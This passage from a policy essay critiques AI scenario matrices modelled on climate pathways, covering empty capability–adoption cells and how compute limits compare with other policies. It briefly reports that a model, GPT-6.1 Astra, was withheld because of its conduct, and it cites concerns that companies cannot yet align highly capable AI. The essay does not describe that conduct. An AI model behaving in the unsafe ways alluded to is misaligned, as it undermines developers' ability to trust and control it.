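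This supplies the missing information but fixes which conditions appear together. If every high-capability row came with weak open-weight models, nobody could use the matrix to study very capable AI that anyone can download. Such fixed mixtures did little harm in the RCPs, because equal forcing leads to roughly similar climates. But Open Frontier suggests that equal AI capability might not lead to similar amounts of crime. The matrix would need at least one variant with a different lag, though two sets of rows would still take less work than a third axis.

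### Combinations that nobody wrote

The matrix also assumes that each row can meet each column. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that capability drives adoption, and sorting its scenarios by those two scores shows the result:

| | Adoption 1–2 | Adoption 3 | Adoption 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability 1** | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | – |
| **Capability 3** | – | – | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
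| **Capability 5** | – | – | Take-Off |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.67. Experts picked the five scenarios for variety, so the correlation reflects their choices and is not evidence about the world. A review of many published scenarios gave climate researchers a firmer basis for separating their axes.

None of the five empty cells seems to be a contradiction. A weak AI can't take over most jobs, but a high adoption score means that AI is part of daily life and business and has a lot of autonomy. A careless or highly competitive society could give that much autonomy to the AI of Slow Burn, which still needs people to step in from time to time. This possibility is worth a scenario because giving that AI so much autonomy would be unwise.

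The empty cells at the lower left are more important. The office expects better AI to earn more trust, but better AI could plausibly earn less. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI even though it displaces few workers, and AI that displaced many would give them more voters. The office says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

The November forecast implies one of these cells, at least for a while. If an AI that can replace the best AI researchers arrives in 2027, hospitals and courts won't have reorganized around it by then. The company that built it would be using it intensively, but the wider economy would hardly be using it. An average adoption score would be low and would miss the use that matters most, because work inside the company moves the world to the next row. GPT-6.1 Astra was a mild example, with new abilities and no public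 users.

In the British authors' defense, no set of scenarios can be complete. CFG, a European think tank, started its own AI scenarios with 25 parameters and cites the SSPs as a precedent for this first step. Even with only two values each, 25 parameters give more than 33 million combinations, so someone has to use their expectations to choose the few that get written.

Authors could at least record why a cell is empty: the combination is contradictory, a model run failed to produce it, it was judged unlikely, or nobody has written it. Only a contradiction should stop another researcher from trying. Until AI scenario authors have models of adoption that can fail to fill a cell, as some climate policy runs did, most of their empty cells will be combinations that were judged unlikely or that nobody has written.

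### The policies that a number suggests

The choice of metric also influences which policies people think of first. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would lower forcing, so in the rows of the matrix it would look much like cutting emissions. But the carbon dioxide would still be in the air, and the oceans would continue to turn more acidic.

With capability on the rows of an AI matrix, slowing AI down is the policy that visibly changes something. Lifland and colleagues recommend a pause or slower "pacing" of AI development, but their reasons go beyond capability. They think that companies aren't on track to align such an AI, and that China could probably steal the method for training it and perhaps the model itself. Better alignment and better security against theft address these two dangers directly, and neither would change the row:

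| Policy | Best AI in existence | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on compute | Improves more slowly | Fewer copies may be able to run |
| Stricter standards for release | Little direct change | The public gets a weaker or safer model |
| Protection against theft | No direct change | Fewer states and criminals have it |
| Faster software updates | No direct change | The same attacks do less damage |
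| Retraining for displaced workers | No direct change | Fewer people stay unemployed |

A capability axis could also misclassify a decision, as the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows. On a chart of released models, OpenAI's decision would look like restraint, because the best available AI stopped improving for a while. But OpenAI made the decision because of the model's conduct, and said it would work on the safety of future models that it expects to be even more capable.

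If effective compute labels the rows, limits on compute look especially attractive, and how attractive depends on the model behind the rows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. A can grow at a steady rate only if that rate is λ/β times the growth rate of E. A limit that halves the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

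At the growth rates used earlier, effective compute grows about 1,450-fold in three years. Suppose a treaty limits the growth of compute to twofold a year instead of fourfold. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 181-fold in three years. If algorithmic efficiency also doubled half as often, growing 1.68-fold a year instead of 2.83-fold, effective compute would grow only 38-fold.

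The second figure makes the treaty look almost five times as effective, but it omits the labor of AI researchers, human or artificial. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this labor now matters a great deal. The AI Futures Model includes it, and a company with excellent AI researchers could partly make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identifies the two main uncertainties in such forecasts as the measurement of algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AI automates. A government that chose a compute limit from the row labels would be relying on assumptions about both that the labels don't show.

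A full matrix can counter this bias better than a single forecast can, because its columns show what retraining or faster software updates would achieve in every row. This only helps if users compare policies by their results. A security ministry could estimate how many attacks on hospitals would succeed under a compute limit, under better protection against theft and under faster updates, and what each policy would cost. The compute limit might still come out best, but the comparison would use a measure that the other two policies can also improve.
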